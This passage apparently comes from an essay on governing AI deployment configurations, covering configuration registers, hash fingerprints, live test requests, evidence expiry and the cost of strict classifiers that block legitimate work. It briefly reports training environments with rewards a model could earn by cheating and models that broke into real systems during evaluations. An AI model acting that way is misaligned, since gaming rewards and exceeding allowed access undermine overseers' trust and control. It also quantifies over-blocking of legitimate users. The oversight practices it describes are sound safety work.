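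In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Each fixed environment had to pass review again before Anthropic could use it.

This is Anthropic's own account, and it concerns training tasks rather than versions that customers could use, but the problem would be much the same for deployments. If a team can properly review ten configurations a month and the company creates fifteen, unreviewed ones will accumulate however careful the team is. Adding automated checks may not be enough, because Anthropic found that its human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

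Conventional software has a longer record of configuration errors. *An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems* (Yin, Ma and colleagues, 2011) examined 546 errors in a commercial storage product and four open-source systems. Depending on the system, 70–86% of the errors were wrong parameter values, and only 12–30% of those involved conflicting values. This fits the AI cases, in which one wrong setting usually did the damage. The study also gives some reason for optimism, because 38–54% of the wrong values broke a clear rule that an automatic check could have enforced.

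An update that misses one copy can still be disastrous. Over several days from 27 July 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers. The eighth still had an old trading function that the firm had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that switched that function on. On 1 August, Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Running the business on one server would have made this mistake impossible, but a simple comparison of the software on all eight would also have prevented the loss, at much lower cost.

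### What to put in a configuration register

A configuration register is a maintained list of live configurations that records each one's owner, users, evidence and expiry date. It should also include internal and test configurations, because the models that broke into real systems in Anthropic's evaluations were running in configurations that no customer used.

This is how an entry might look for the invented developer's main model at the intermediate classifier level, with the coding prompt and both tools:

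| Field | Entry at launch on 1 March |
|---|---|
| Exact settings | Weights snapshot, full system prompt, classifier version 12 and its threshold, named fallback model, search and code execution, default effort |
| Fingerprint | A short code calculated from these settings |
| Where it runs | The developer's API and one cloud service |
| Owner | A named person and a deputy, who can both switch it off |
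| Reason | The strict classifier blocks too much authorised security work |
| Users | 40 vetted firms, with a limit of 60 |
| Direct evidence | Classifier tests, prompt tests and 74 hours of red-teaming in February |
| Proxy evidence | Capability tests with safeguards off; biology tests from the strict version |
| Exceptions | One firm has zero data retention until 31 May |
| Safeguard evidence expires | 31 August |
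| Variant ends | 28 February next year |

Each piece of evidence should include the fingerprint of the configuration tested. Readers can then tell direct evidence from proxy evidence without guessing from a product name.

The settings should name exact versions. In the June system card, Anthropic described Fable 5's fallback in its apps as "the most recent Claude Opus model". Taken literally, this means that releasing a new Opus would also change Fable 5, even if the Fable team did nothing. Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2 named a specific fallback for each type of request, which is much easier to test.

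### Checking the live setting against the tested one

A program can calculate the fingerprint with a hash function, which turns text or a file of any length into a short code. Changing one character of the system prompt produces a different code. The developer runs the program once when it tests the configuration and again, perhaps every hour, on the settings of each live platform. If the codes differ, the program alerts the owner. The list of approved users changes too often to include in the fingerprint, so the developer should check it separately.

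A program that checks the settings actually in use would catch an unapproved prompt or an old classifier. It wouldn't catch the August 2025 faults that came from routing or a chip's software, because the model's written settings could be correct while the service behaved wrongly.

The developer should therefore also send test requests through the live service, including some that the classifier ought to block. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, the developer needs to send 373 to have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. At the 0.18% peak on Amazon's service, the developer would need about 1,660. A request that hits the fault might still get a normal-looking answer, so each response should record which group of servers produced it.

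Some changes happen outside the developer's systems. Irregular points out that after an evaluator designs a test that includes a fictional company, somebody can register a website with the same name. The risk would change even though the environment's settings stayed the same, so the evaluator has to search for the name again before each run.

Besides any formal reassessment that the developer's framework or the law requires, five events should prompt the owner to retest at least part of the configuration:

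- The fingerprint changes.
- The fallback model or another shared part changes.
- A related variant fails a test or has an incident.
- The number of users reaches its limit.
- Some of the evidence expires.

How much the developer retests should depend on what changed. The earlier grades for proxy evidence show which results the developer can usually keep.

Different kinds of evidence should have different expiry dates. Evidence that a model resists jailbreaks goes out of date quickly, so six months is a fairly generous limit. Capability results can stay valid until the weights, tools or best available scaffolds change. If safeguard evidence expires and nobody renews it, users should move to the strict version automatically. A security firm could be responding to an attack when this happens, so the developer should warn customers in advance and allow one short extension.

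### One entry from launch to retirement

The invented entry might change like this over a year:

| Date | What happens | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The variant launches | Confirms that the fingerprints on both platforms match the tested one |
| 10 April | Version 13 of the classifier fixes a jailbreak, but the cloud service can't install it until 17 April | Releases the fix on the API immediately, lists two fingerprints for a week and reruns the classifier tests |
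| 31 May | The firm with zero retention asks to keep it | Extends the exception once, to 31 August, and records the reason |
| 12 June | An engineer edits the prompt without approval | Gets an alert within an hour, restores the old prompt and looks at conversations from that hour |
| 20 July | A 61st firm applies | Keeps it waiting until colleagues have reviewed the misuse argument for a larger group |
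| 31 August | The safeguard evidence and the retention exception expire | Renews the evidence with another 74 hours of red-teaming, and ends the exception |
| 15 November | A better model comes out, and most firms move to it | Stops accepting new firms and tells the rest about the end date |
| 28 February | The variant ends | Removes access, deletes the old prompt from live systems and checks that requests to the old name fail |

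The April entry allows a week of inconsistency because holding back the fix would leave every customer exposed. If the update had loosened the classifier, the owner should have tested it before releasing it anywhere.

Deleting old settings matters because the failures of Grok in July 2025 and Knight Capital in 2012 both involved something that was no longer in use but hadn't been removed. The developer should still keep an archived copy that live systems can't load, along with the evidence and access records, in case of a later investigation.

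Removing old settings can also cause problems. In August 2025 Anthropic deleted a workaround from the previous December because it believed it had fixed the underlying fault. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault, which then began to affect users. Owners should test the system after removing a setting, just as they would after adding one.

### When to refuse, merge or retire a variant

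A developer should refuse a new variant if it can't answer any one of these questions:

- Who needs it, and why won't an existing variant do?
- Who will own it?
- Which evidence can it share, and who will produce the rest?
- Does the team have enough time to renew that evidence as well as everything it already maintains?
- When will it end?

The question about time is the easiest to ignore when a large customer makes a request. With 900 hours a year for red-teaming and 74 hours needed to test each set of safeguards, the team can complete 12 rounds a year. If it already maintains six sets and retests each one every six months, it uses all 12. To add a seventh set, the developer would have to hire more staff, rely on older evidence or retire another set, and it should decide which before agreeing to the request.

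Two variants are good candidates for merging if they have similar users and the difference between them no longer matters much. The merged variant should normally keep the stricter safeguards and the smaller set of tools. The invented developer could cut its register from 12 live configurations to six by offering only the larger tool set, but that would give every search-only customer code execution, which they never asked for.

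A variant should be retired when its end date arrives, when nobody will take responsibility for it, or when its safety evidence has expired and its remaining users don't justify new tests. Very low usage is another good reason to retire it, since few people are likely to notice if something goes wrong.

#### The cost to legitimate users

Removing a variant can hurt the people who use it. Suppose the 60 firms in the example each have 100 legitimate sessions a week, and the strict classifier would block 20% of them while the intermediate one blocks 4%. Moving everyone to the strict version would block an extra 960 legitimate sessions a week, or about 50,000 a year. It would save the developer 148 hours of red-teaming a year, plus the work of routine checks. If the safety case for the intermediate version is sound, keeping it is clearly worthwhile. If only two firms used it, moving them would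 block 32 more sessions a week, and the developer could reasonably decide to use those hours elsewhere.

Variants can also make a release possible. thezvi argues that the realistic alternative to Fable 5 was Opus for every request, because Anthropic wouldn't have given the public an unrestricted Mythos. On this view, the restrictions on Fable were annoying but still left most users better off. This seems right, though it assumes that Anthropic couldn't have made the classifiers precise enough to offer everyone the same version.

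Better classifiers are the most attractive way to reduce the number of variants, but developers can't always produce them quickly. Anthropic warned that making the safeguard against rival AI development visible would mean more false alarms, since users could now see when they had triggered it. Anthropic also accepted more false alarms in ordinary coding when it added the cyber classifier in July. Both changes kept Fable 5 as a single public version but inconvenienced some people with harmless requests.

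Merging configurations also means that one mistake reaches more people. A bad edit to a prompt shared by 12 configurations affects the users of all 12, rather than just one. A developer that merges configurations should therefore release each change to a small group of users first, even though this temporarily adds a configuration.

A strict limit on variants can backfire if staff make informal exceptions instead. An engineer might switch off a classifier for one important customer and plan to switch it back on later. That customer then has a relaxed variant that doesn't appear in the register and has no owner or end date. Every exception should count as a variant in the register, and the system should block any configuration that isn't registered.
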